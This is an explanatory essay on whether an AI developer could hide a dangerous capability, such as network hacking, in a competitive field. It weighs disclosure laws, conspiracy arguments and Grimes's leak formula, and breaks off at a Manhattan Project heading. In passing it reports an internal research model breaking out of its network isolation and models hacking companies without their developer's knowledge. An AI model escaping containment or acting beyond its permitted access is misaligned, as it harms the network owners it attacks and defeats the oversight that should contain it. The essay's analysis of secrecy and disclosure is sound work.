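# Could a dangerous AI capability be kept secret in a competitive research community?

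## What would be hidden, and from whom

A small number of companies and state bodies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They test these models before anyone else can use them, so they can learn about a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, well before governments, rivals or the public do. Some people worry that a developer could keep such an ability secret. Others reply that no single group can suppress a breakthrough when many rivals are working on the same problem, an argument usually made against the belief in a hidden cure for cancer. Whether that argument applies to AI depends first on what a developer would be hiding and from whom.

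### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer sets these numbers by training the model. In the first stage, pretraining, software repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text. Anthropic, an American developer, gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking skill. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms, as including public information from the internet, private datasets and text generated by other models.

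After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the raw model into a usable assistant and to strengthen particular skills. They often do this through reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly attempts a task and receives rewards for completing it. Recent gains come increasingly from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an article on an international scientific assessment. A new capability can therefore appear after the long pretraining run is over.

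A capability is something a person can get an AI system to do, such as find and exploit software flaws. It is safety-relevant if it could cause or enable severe harm, or if others need to know about it to protect themselves. A capability is distinct from the model that has it, and a developer can release one model in versions with different capabilities. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, used the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5. Axios, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), reported that Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

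Developers test a model throughout training, using saved copies called snapshots. They also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the finished product's safeguards and so show more clearly what the model can do. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new precautions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that such thresholds were common.

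The next category is internal use by the developer, inside its own organisation and before or without public release. Staff use the model for programming, research and producing training data. Several definitions in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) are based on exclusive access, meaning that employees can use the model and outsiders cannot, apart from perhaps a few invited experts. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) instead define internal use by the task, and include any model that a developer uses for privileged work such as AI research, even if the public can use it too. Their definition suits a regulator who wants to know what is shaping the next model. Exclusive access is the better test for a question about secrecy, because outsiders can examine a public model themselves.

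*Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that companies typically use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Some models are never released. In the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected a public release.

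The internal-public gap is the difference, in time or in ability, between a developer's best model and the best model it offers the public. Its size depends heavily on how it is measured. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily and which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On Anthropic's own capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put that at about a month of progress and guessed that this was too low. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The gap was probably wider still for hacking, because when members of the public asked Fable 5 for help with it, Opus 4.8 might answer instead.

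A developer that releases a model can sell access while keeping the weights private, or limit access to chosen partners. It can also publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model, which is then called open-weight.

### The research community

Frontier developers, the companies and state bodies that train the most capable models or models close to them, are only part of the community that might discover or expose a secret. Universities study released models, train smaller ones and teach many of the people the companies later hire. State laboratories do their own research, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test companies' models and safeguards. Journals and conferences review and publish papers, but companies don't have to submit their work.

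Outside evaluators sometimes see models that the public cannot. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included access to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.

Regulators have also begun to ask for information. The main American example is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. It requires most public reporting when a developer "deploys" the model to third parties, but giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Other rules leave similar gaps. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a blurred boundary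 between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", which can let a system in daily use inside a company escape obligations altogether.

### What a developer can keep secret

A developer can hide a capability's existence, the method used to obtain it, the model itself, or the evidence that the capability is dangerous. Outsiders can know about one of these without knowing about another, though people often fail to distinguish them.

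A model can be public while its full capability stays hidden. Most large developers of image generators, for example, train the public versions to refuse some requests and add watermarks to the output. People can use such a model every day without learning how convincing the pictures from an unrestricted version would be. METR uses this example in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and points out that people who knew of the capability could be suitably distrustful of images, while people who did not might be fooled by them.

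The clearest case of a secret method comes from quantum computing. In March 2026, researchers at Google published new estimates of the resources a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography behind many blockchains. They withheld the quantum circuits, which specify how to carry out the attack, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the details behind it. Google Research presented this in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* as a way to warn people without arming attackers. Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, did not expect the arrangement to last the year.

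A model can stay private even when its achievements are famous. Business Today reported in *'Stop training new models'* that an unreleased research version of Claude helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Anyone could infer from the proof that Anthropic had a model with remarkable mathematical ability, but very few people could test its other abilities.

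Evidence of danger can reach the public later than other information about a company's models. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an internal research model broke through the barriers that isolated it from outside networks. The company made this public on 18 November, 59 days after the pause began, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). Until then, outsiders knew that OpenAI was training powerful models but lacked this concrete reason to worry about one of them.

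### The people who do not know

Rivals who learned of the capability would try to reproduce it, and might speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues warn that even news that a developer had shifted much of its computing power to internal use could push competitors to do the same. Developers also fear direct copying. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is ramping up security* that OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its systems on the output of OpenAI's models.

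Regulators can know things that the public does not. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The bill's drafters at one stage required public disclosure of such assessments but later removed the requirement, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift from public to private disclosure, in both voluntary commitments and recent laws.

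The public matters mainly because it includes the people who would have to defend themselves. A company with an old, vulnerable network can repair it, disconnect parts of it or watch it more closely, but it has little reason to hurry if nobody has told it about a new kind of attacker.

A developer can also hide a capability from most of its own staff. OpenAI uses "information tenting", in which employees may work only on projects for which they hold specific clearance. While its o1 model was in development under the codename Strawberry, only cleared colleagues could discuss it with the team. This reduces the number of people who could leak the secret or object.

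The developer itself may not know what its models have done or can do. In August 2026, members of the US Congress wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked companies without Anthropic's knowledge (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). If nobody has noticed a capability, nobody is hiding it, but outsiders are as unprepared as if it were being kept secret.

### What counts as concealment

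Concealment means keeping a capability, or the evidence that it is dangerous, from people who would act on it, whether by lying or by staying silent. It is always relative to an audience. A developer that confidentially reports a capability to a state office conceals it from the public and its rivals, but not from the state.

Ordinary trade secrecy mostly falls outside this definition, because it protects methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 14 companies on how much they disclose, and only two, IBM and Writer, disclosed how much computing power their final training run had used. Competitors would like those numbers, but a hospital defending its network has no direct use for them. However, Charnock and colleagues argue that knowing the share of computing power that goes to internal models would help outsiders predict what those models can do, so a secret about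 method can also obscure a capability.

A developer can also announce a capability openly but restrict who can use it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest abilities in that area (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Network owners could not use those abilities, but they knew about them and could prepare.

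It is harder to say whether delayed publication counts as concealment. Anthropic told readers that its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 would appear shortly after the model's launch, so they knew to expect it. METR compares such delays to responsible disclosure of software flaws, which does not require announcing a flaw as soon as someone finds it. The comparison seems right as long as the people who must act first also hear first. A delay becomes concealment when it uses up the time others had to protect themselves.

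By this standard OpenAI's 59-day wait looks doubtful, at least if the company told no one outside in the meantime. Other developers do act on such news. Mowshowitz notes that earlier events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to do a large review of its past test runs, and that only through this review did Anthropic find its own three hacking incidents. Still, a company needs some time to find out what went wrong, and a hasty account may mislead.

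Suppose a company announces a new model, describes its abilities and publishes a list of test results, but leaves out the worst one. This is concealment even though everything it published is true, because the missing result is evidence of danger and some readers would have acted on it. The announcement may even make matters worse, since readers tend to assume a published list is complete.

SB 53 covers part of this case. A large frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A worrying result that falls short of this may go unreported. The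 company may also redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the nature of the redactions and justify them.

A marked redaction is milder than an omission, because readers at least learn that something is missing and can press for it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report blacked out an entire incident. The company had asked its own Mythos 5 model to review the draft, and it published the model's criticism that the incident was among the most informative about how the company's models behave and that the report could have included an abstracted account (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). There can be good reasons for such a redaction. METR concedes that secrecy about a model provides some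 security, and for its earlier report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. Even if the 2026 redaction was justified, it concealed the incident's content from the public.

### Developer A

A hypothetical company, Developer A, has trained a new model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Sixty of its employees know this and have not told their other colleagues, any regulator or any outside evaluator. Rival developers and the people who run the networks also do not know.

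Developer A is concealing that the capability exists, along with the internal test results that show how dangerous it is. It has also said nothing about the model or its training, but that alone would be normal for an unreleased product. Outsiders can guess that the company is training something, as its competitors are. Nobody at Developer A has made a false statement, and its customers still use an older model that lacks the capability.

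## The argument that a breakthrough cannot be suppressed

Developer A's secret could come out if one of the sixty employees talks, a rival builds a model with the same ability, or an outside tester gets access and discovers it. The no-suppression argument holds that something like this is bound to happen. People usually use the argument against the belief that drug companies are hiding a cure for cancer.

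### The hidden cancer cure

People who believe in the hidden cure usually say that companies earn more from years of treatment than they would from curing patients. In the survey study *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, this conspiracy theory received the highest average agreement of those that participants rated, but its average of 2.23 was still below the scale's midpoint of 3.

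Much of the usual reply to the claim that a cancer cure is being hidden is about whether such a cure could exist. Cancer is a group of more than 200 diseases that start in different kinds of cell and have different weaknesses, so a single cure probably doesn't exist. CCLG's *Busting the conspiracy*, an article from a British children's cancer charity, opens with this point, but it doesn't help with AI, where the worry is about an ability that a model really has. The useful part of the reply starts by supposing that a company has found a cure and wants to keep it secret.

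Steven Novella, a neurologist at Yale University, argues in Science-Based Medicine's *The Hidden Cancer Cure* that a cancer cure would be the last step in a large body of publicly available research, so other researchers could repeat that step even if a company hid it. In The NESS's *The Cancer Cure Conspiracy Again* (2023), he adds that drug companies generally don't do the basic research that finds new ways to attack a disease. Academic researchers do it and publish it, and their universities patent the novel parts and license them to different companies. A company with a cure would therefore never own all the knowledge behind it. It would also have foreign competitors, in China for example, who would be delighted to expose it.

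The company could not even confirm that it had a cure without outsiders. A drug that kills cancer cells in the laboratory may harm patients or do nothing for them, and CCLG says developing a new medicine takes 10 to 15 years. Novella estimates that proving a drug cures just one type of cancer would cost about $100 million, if not more. The trials involve patients, research institutions and regulators, so by the time the company was sure it had a cure, many other people would know too. An AI developer, by contrast, can test a model on its own computers.

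The company also seems to have little reason to hide a cure. The researchers could expect Nobel Prizes, and the company billions in sales. Patents on its existing cancer drugs will expire, so it always needs new drugs. Some believers in a hidden cure object that nobody can patent a cheap natural remedy. Childs (2014) replies in *Don’t believe the hype*, an article for the charity Cancer Research UK, that companies can repackage a molecule and patent the result. CCLG gives the example of Kaftrio, a drug that can greatly reduce the other medicines and hospital care that people with cystic fibrosis need. Its maker put it on sale at a very high price.

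Some cancer researchers have no drug sales to protect. Charities and government scientists can study treatments that will never make money, and Cancer Research UK has funded large trials of aspirin, a drug first made in 1897. Public health services in Canada, Britain and the rest of Europe would save a great deal of money if a cure were released.

Finally, about half of people in the UK will get cancer at some point, so people hiding a cure would be letting their own relatives die. When a reader argued that confidentiality agreements would keep employees quiet, Novella replied in the NESS post that he would break such an agreement without hesitation, and that the media attention alone would be worth millions to a whistleblower. This is the weakest part of the case, since it rests largely on his prediction of how he would act. Another article on Science-Based Medicine acknowledges that the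 tobacco industry conspired to suppress evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and many people in that industry must have had relatives who smoked. However, tobacco companies were hiding evidence against their own product, whereas a cure would be a new product to sell.

The argument is persuasive for cancer because the company would have to block all of these routes at once for a very long time. Novella was responding to a commenter who believed that Royal Rife, an American who built a radio-wave device, had cured cancer about 70 years earlier. If he had, every company, university, charity and health service in the field must have missed the cure or kept quiet about it ever since.

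### The six premises

Applied to a dangerous AI capability, the argument has six premises:

1. Someone who knows will talk.
2. Rivals will find the same thing.
3. At least one finder gains by announcing it.
4. Outside checks or physical traces would reveal it.
5. Somebody knows that the capability exists.
6. Exposure comes soon enough to matter.

People who argue about a suppressed cancer cure usually leave premises 5 and 6 unstated because both are easy to grant. The accusation is that companies know about the cure, and a cure released ten years late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. Both premises are less certain for AI. A model may have an ability that nobody has tested for, and a hospital gains little if it learns only after a break-in that a model can break into its network.

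A leak can expose a secret without help from rivals or regulators, but only if people believe it. If a drunk employee confesses to a stranger in a bar, the stranger will probably dismiss the confession unless documents, recordings or other witnesses support it.

Rediscovery exposes a capability only if a finder announces or leaks it. If five developers find the same capability and all prefer silence, it stays secret. Rediscovery still makes exposure more likely, because it increases the number of people who might talk and brings in companies with different interests. A drug company with no cancer treatments on the market, for instance, has no existing profits from such treatments to protect. The announcement premise can support the conclusion without rediscovery, but only if the original finder gains from announcing, in which case the capability would be secret only briefly, if at all.

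An outside check can be enough to reveal a dangerous capability if the examiner tests for it and tells the people who need to know. Physical traces usually require further investigation. For example, heavy electricity use might suggest that a company is training a large model, but someone still has to work out what the model can do.

Leaks and announcements require that somebody already knows about the capability, but an outside tester may find something the developer missed. The argument succeeds if a leak, an announcement or an outside check exposes the capability before the damage is done. Rediscovery makes leaks and announcements more likely.

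This structure favours people who think secrets come out, since only one route has to work. But the routes can fail together, because the secrecy that makes a leak from Developer A less likely also leaves fewer people who could mention the model to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

### Keeley on large institutions

Philosophers have examined the argument as part of a wider debate about conspiracy theories. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) asked whether a general rule could let people reject such theories without examining each one, much as David Hume had argued about reports of miracles. He concluded that there was no such rule. Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels, were real conspiracies that shared the features of the theories he wanted to reject. But he thought a conspiracy theory could become less believable as it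 aged.

His main example was the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, which killed about 168 people. According to one theory, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew about the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. At first the supposed cover-up involves only the agents and their immediate superiors. Then the FBI investigates and reports no cover-up, so believers must add the FBI to the conspiracy. Reporters find nothing either, so believers must include them too. With each investigation that finds no cover-up, believers have to distrust more people and institutions, and eventually they have little reason to trust anything.

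Keeley also argued that government agencies consist of "too many people with too many different agendas" for anyone to control. He found it implausible that no agent in Oklahoma would reveal the truth out of guilt or self-interest, even to a lover or a relative. He noted that even military and intelligence agencies suffer from leaks and rumours.

The point about growing distrust is weak in the case of Developer A, because it depends on a history of investigations that found nothing, and nobody has investigated Developer A. To believe that its secret exists, we only have to suppose that sixty people have kept quiet so far. Keeley himself observed that President Nixon and Oliver North, a central figure in Iran-Contra, thwarted many early attempts to uncover what they were doing. Investigators who had insisted on strict standards of proof might have given up too soon.

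Keeley's point about leaks applies more directly, though guilt may work differently in an AI company. He knew of no popular conspiracy theory in which powerful people were secretly doing good. An AI developer's employees might sincerely think they were doing good by keeping a capability secret, because announcing it could help attackers, an excuse that scientists hiding a cancer cure would not have. Google's researchers withheld their quantum circuits because of the same worry.

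The philosopher Lee Basham raises a more radical objection to relying on outside investigators. Buzaglo (2025), in *Toxic Conspiracy Theories as Epistemically Illuminating Falsehoods*, first restates Keeley's reasoning as the "public trust argument": the press and law enforcement are generally trustworthy, so the public would probably have heard about a vast conspiracy, especially a long-lasting one involving serious crimes. Buzaglo then describes Basham's reply that some truths would damage public confidence so much that institutions prefer not to look for them. Editors and officials leave the subject alone without anyone having to order a cover-up. Basham's view implies that the worst conspiracies are the most likely to stay hidden.

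This reply works best when all the possible investigators have a stake in the same social order, and much less well when some are foreign competitors who would happily embarrass a rival. Still, Basham identifies a weakness in the premise about outside checks, which holds only if the people able to check want to know the answer. A government that depends on a developer's models might not want to find out that one of them is dangerous.

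### Ross's three versions

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross (2022) calls the point about leaks the "argument from loose lips". He applies it to what he calls big-secret conspiracies, which involve a large group and have not been exposed. Ross considers a conspiracy exposed only if a reputable news source affirms that it exists, so rumours don't count. He distinguishes three versions of the argument.

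The epistemic version, which he finds in Keeley, is about what people have good reason to believe. To reasonably believe in a big-secret conspiracy, people must also believe that a large group can work together in secret. People who know how many ways such a secret can come out have good reason to doubt that, so they shouldn't believe in the conspiracy unless they have other evidence.

The alethic version, from the Greek word for truth, is about whether a conspiracy exists. On this version, any big conspiracy would have come out by now, so any theory about one that has not come out is false.

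The statistical version replaces this certainty with a probability. Ross takes it from the researcher David Robert Grimes, who used the number of people who share a secret, the chance that each will reveal it in a given year, and the time that has passed to estimate how likely the secret is to leak.

The difference matters to the people who run the networks that Developer A's model could attack. If they hear a vague rumour about the model, the epistemic version may justify them in ignoring it, but they would still be unprotected. To feel safe, they need a claim about what is happening inside the company, either the alethic version or a statistical estimate.

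Ross does not think any version of the argument rules out as much as its users hope. One problem is that the usual reasons support only the claim that a large group can't work together in secret for a long time. A new secret might still hold, because investigations are often slow and conspirators have good reasons to be careful. The statistical version applies to some new secrets, but only when enough people would have to be involved.

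Small groups that never need to recruit are another problem for the argument. Keeley's Oklahoma City conspiracy grows because each new set of investigators has to join it. Ross points out that the agents could have fooled the investigators instead. If the cover-up was good enough, the FBI and the press would have found too little evidence to accuse anyone, and the secret could have stayed with a small team. Grimes's method gives a group of 100 people only about a 4% chance of exposure in a century. Other theories require a much larger group. A conspiracy to fake climate change, for example, would need tens of thousands of scientists, because so many have published research on it.

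Ross also questions whether people reveal secrets as readily as proponents of the argument assume. Someone who exposes a conspiracy may lose their income and reputation, owe damages, struggle to find another job or go to prison. Perhaps secrets come out anyway, but Ross knows of no study of human behaviour that supports this claim. The reader who wrote to Novella about confidentiality agreements therefore had a better point than Novella acknowledged, although it applied only to leaks and not to the other obstacles to hiding a cure.

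Finally, a general argument about secrecy can't settle a case in which there is specific evidence. Ross compares this to winning a lottery. A win is very unlikely, but someone who sees their numbers on television and checks the ticket should believe they have won. Similarly, if an employee of Developer A produced internal test results, it would be a mistake to dismiss them by arguing that such a secret would already have leaked.

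Developer A's secret is new, and few people know it. That can remain the case as long as the company keeps the model to itself and nobody outside asks about it. If the company sold the model, or used it widely in its own work, many more people could notice what it can do.

### Decades or six months

The claim that no secret of this kind lasts for decades is easy to confuse with the much stronger claim that none lasts six months. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but the weaker one could be true even if some secrets lasted nine years.

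A conspiracy exposed after five years supports the claim that secrets cannot be kept for decades, but it is a counterexample to the claim that they cannot be kept for six months. Lists of famous scandals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. Buzaglo mentions the US Central Intelligence Agency's role in foreign coups and its secret MKUltra programme, both of which seemed implausible when first alleged but were later documented. He adds that confirming such allegations typically takes long and difficult investigations.

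Someone who denies that there is a hidden cancer cure only has to claim that a breakthrough cannot be kept secret for decades. Believers think the cure has existed for many years while patients went on dying. They do not mean a company that kept quiet about a promising drug for six months while it prepared a patent application.

The claim that a breakthrough cannot be kept secret for decades does address the fear that an AI developer could keep a decisive ability to itself for a generation. Most of the danger is more immediate, since a new model typically spends only weeks or months in internal use before its release. Six months is a round number, and the period that matters depends on how fast someone could use the capability and how fast others could prepare. But six months could easily be long enough in the case of Developer A's model. If the secret came out in the second year, network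 owners could repair their systems, but by then the attackers might have taken what they wanted.

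## How long a group can keep a secret

Whether Developer A's secret lasts six months depends partly on the sixty employees who know it. The statistical argument about leaks relies on a formula by the physicist David Robert Grimes, whose results journalists have often cited against conspiracy theories. The formula contains a mistake and the numbers he put into it are doubtful, but a corrected version can still show how likely a company's staff would have to be to leak before secrecy became hopeless.

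### Grimes's formula

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models a group of N people who share a secret. Each has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any one year, deliberately or by mistake. The model leaves out discovery by outsiders, so its results are relevant only to the first premise, that someone who knows will talk.

If each of N people has a chance p of leaking the secret within a year, and they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet for the year is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

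Grimes then treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate, such as cars arriving at a traffic light. If such events happen on average φ times a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is exp(−φt), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Grimes uses the yearly chance of a leak as φ. The probability L that the secret has come out after t years is then:

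L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance in 2013. In 1972, Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left African American men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, revealed in 1998 that its forensic methods were unsound. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated the lowest p consistent with that assumption.

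| Secret | People counted | Years kept | p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes's lowest estimate is that one person in about 244,000 exposes the secret each year, and his highest is one in about 4,100. He used the lowest to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. For a hidden cancer cure, he counted 714,000 people, the peak staff of eight large drug companies, and calculated a 95% chance of exposure within 3.17 years. A faked moon landing, involving the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, would reach the same chance of exposure in 3.68 years.

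He also calculated how large a group could be if it wanted to keep its chance of exposure at or below 5%:

| Years | Largest group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2,521 |
| 10 | 1,257 |
| 15 | 838 |
| 20 | 628 |
| 25 | 502 |
| 30 | 418 |
| 40 | 313 |
| 50 | 251 |
| 100 | 125 |

(His own table has 2,531 for five years, but his text and his formula both give 2,521.)

These limits are strict because they allow only a 5% risk of exposure. If conspirators accepted an even chance of exposure over five years, their group could have more than 30,000 members. With Grimes's own value of p, a group of 1,000 would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure, although he concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

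### Why no secret comes out in under three years

The mistake is in φ, which should be the average number of leaks per year and could be three or ten in a huge group. Grimes instead used the probability of at least one leak in a year, which cannot exceed 1. As a result, L cannot exceed 1 − exp(−t) however many people know the secret, so it takes at least ln 20 years, or about 3.0, to reach 95%.

The correction is simple. If N people keep quiet for t years, that makes Nt person-years of silence, so the chance of exposure is:

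L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

With this version, the chance of exposure reaches 95% after about 1.03 years for the cancer cure conspiracy and about 1.8 years for the moon landing hoax. The correction makes little difference for smaller groups. For a vaccine conspiracy among 22,000 public health staff, it lowers Grimes's estimate from 34.78 years to about 33.

Grimes inadvertently confirmed the problem in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), which used the same formula but measured time in weeks. The formula gave a conspiracy of 886,640 drug-company employees a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. With time measured in years, it would have given about 3.1 years for the same group, but the choice of unit shouldn't change how long a secret lasts.

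Readers found a separate error within days of the original paper's publication. In a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that the formula fails when the group shrinks, for example because members die. For shrinking groups, Grimes's curves for the probability of exposure rose and then fell, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes accepted the point, and in *Correction* (2016) he added up the changing leak rate over time instead. But he kept the yearly term that cannot exceed 1, so the three-year minimum remains.

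Grimes and the journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied that the main conclusions still held because they concerned groups of constant size. They were right about that, and removing the three-year minimum only makes the largest conspiracies look more fragile. The doubts about p are more serious.

### Estimating p from exposed secrets

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained that Grimes had only three examples and had guessed how many people were involved in each. When Robbins raised the small number of examples on the journal's site, Bauch answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest of them. Richard Tol, another commenter, replied that the observations were still too few to support any conclusion.

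All three secrets came out, so adding more exposed secrets would not have solved the problem. Hagen makes this a central objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), and Robbins raises it too. Suppose that a hundred groups each try to keep a secret and three fail. A researcher who can study only those three will conclude that people are much worse at keeping secrets than they are. The researcher can't correct for this by counting the other 97, because nobody outside those groups knows about their secrets.

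Grimes conceded in his original paper that using exposed conspiracies might make p too high, but he thought his other choices more than made up for it. He added that even fairly small conspiracies such as Watergate had come out quickly, but this doesn't answer the objection, because Watergate was also exposed. His other choices did lower p, however. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as insiders, although Robbins suggests that hundreds or even tens may have known about PRISM. If 300 people knew, p would be a hundred times higher. The two errors affect p in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is bigger.

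Grimes's estimates of p also depend on the year he counts from. For the FBI, he counted from 1992, when Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the laboratory's methods. Had he counted from 1932, when the laboratory opened, p would have been more than ten times lower. For Tuskegee, he counted from 1947, reasoning that the study became unethical once doctors had penicillin and withheld it. Hagen objects that doctors had deceived the men since 1932, and that the model is supposed to measure how long people kept a secret, whether or not the secret was unethical. Counting from 1932 would lengthen the period from 25 years to 40 and lower the Tuskegee estimate of p to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶.

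Hagen goes too far in claiming that the forty years refute Grimes outright. He argues that if several thousand people once kept such a secret for four decades, nobody can safely dismiss a theory about a conspiracy of similar size and age. But one case shows only that such a secret can last, and at Grimes's lowest value of p, the corrected formula gives 6,700 people about a one-in-three chance of keeping a secret for forty years. Tuskegee is also a strange example of a secret, as Hagen himself notes, because the researchers published their results in medical journals and hid the truth from the patients.

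Hagen is more persuasive about the size of the group. If a few scientists at Merck found a cure for cancer and managers suppressed it, he asks, why would everyone at Merck have to know, let alone everyone at Pfizer? In his 2021 paper, Grimes answers that scientists check each other's claims, so a false claim could survive only if all the experts joined in. That is a good reply when outsiders can examine the evidence, as they can in climate science, but Developer A's model is on the company's computers, where no rival scientist can test it.

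### Six months at an AI company

The table below applies the corrected formula to three groups of insiders, using Grimes's lowest and highest values of p. Each figure is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret.

| People who know | Six months, low p | One year, low p | Six months, high p | One year, high p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 11.5% |
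| 5,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 45.8% | 70.6% |

For a group of 5,000, how long a secret lasts depends heavily on p. At the low value, a company that told its entire staff about a dangerous capability could expect one leak in about 49 years. At the high value, it would have a slightly better than even chance of keeping the secret for six months.

Both values imply that the secret would be safe with Developer A's sixty employees for an absurdly long time. The chance of exposure would take about 12,200 years to reach 95% at the low value and about 200 years at the high value. Ross got a similar result from Grimes's original formula, which gives about 7,327 years for 100 conspirators.

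The low value makes a leak look very unlikely even at a large company because it is a rate per employee. Grimes divided the exposure of PRISM among 30,000 people over six years, and most of them had probably never heard of the programme. The table applies this rate to people who know the secret, who are much more likely to reveal it than colleagues who don't. If 300 people knew about PRISM, the same method gives Developer A's group about a 1.2% chance of a leak within six months, or about 12% if only 30 knew.

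For sixty people to have an even chance of a leak within six months, p, each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, would have to be about 2.3%. That is more than ninety times Grimes's highest estimate, but it doesn't seem impossible for people who strongly disagree with what their employer is doing. Real leaks are also less independent than the formula assumes. One alarming incident could make several employees want to talk in the same week, while a loyal team might stay quiet for years.

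### Bletchley Park

Britain's wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park is the best-known example of a large group that kept a secret. Its staff grew from about 130 in 1939 to nearly 10,000 by 1945, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). They read messages that the Germans believed were secure. Much of the work stayed secret until 1974, according to History Learning's *Bletchley Park*. That year, Frederick Winterbotham, a former intelligence officer, published the first popular British account of it.

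Ignoring deaths, 10,000 people keeping a secret from 1945 to 1974 would have kept it for a total of about 290,000 person-years. Grimes's high value of p implies about 71 leaks in that time, each enough to expose the secret. His low value implies about a 31% chance of the secret lasting that long. Many of the staff probably knew little beyond their own task, but even if only a thousand understood what they were part of, their chance of keeping the secret that long would still be less than one in a thousand at the high value.

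Bletchley is therefore strong evidence that thousands of people can keep a secret for decades. It is weaker evidence about AI companies. The staff had all signed the Official Secrets Act, a law against revealing government secrets, and an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture says that some veterans still won't discuss their work. They were also helping to win a war and had little reason to feel guilty about their work. AI researchers work in peacetime for private companies and can leave for a rival.

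John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union, but the British public did not find out about the codebreaking for another three decades.

### The Manhattan Project

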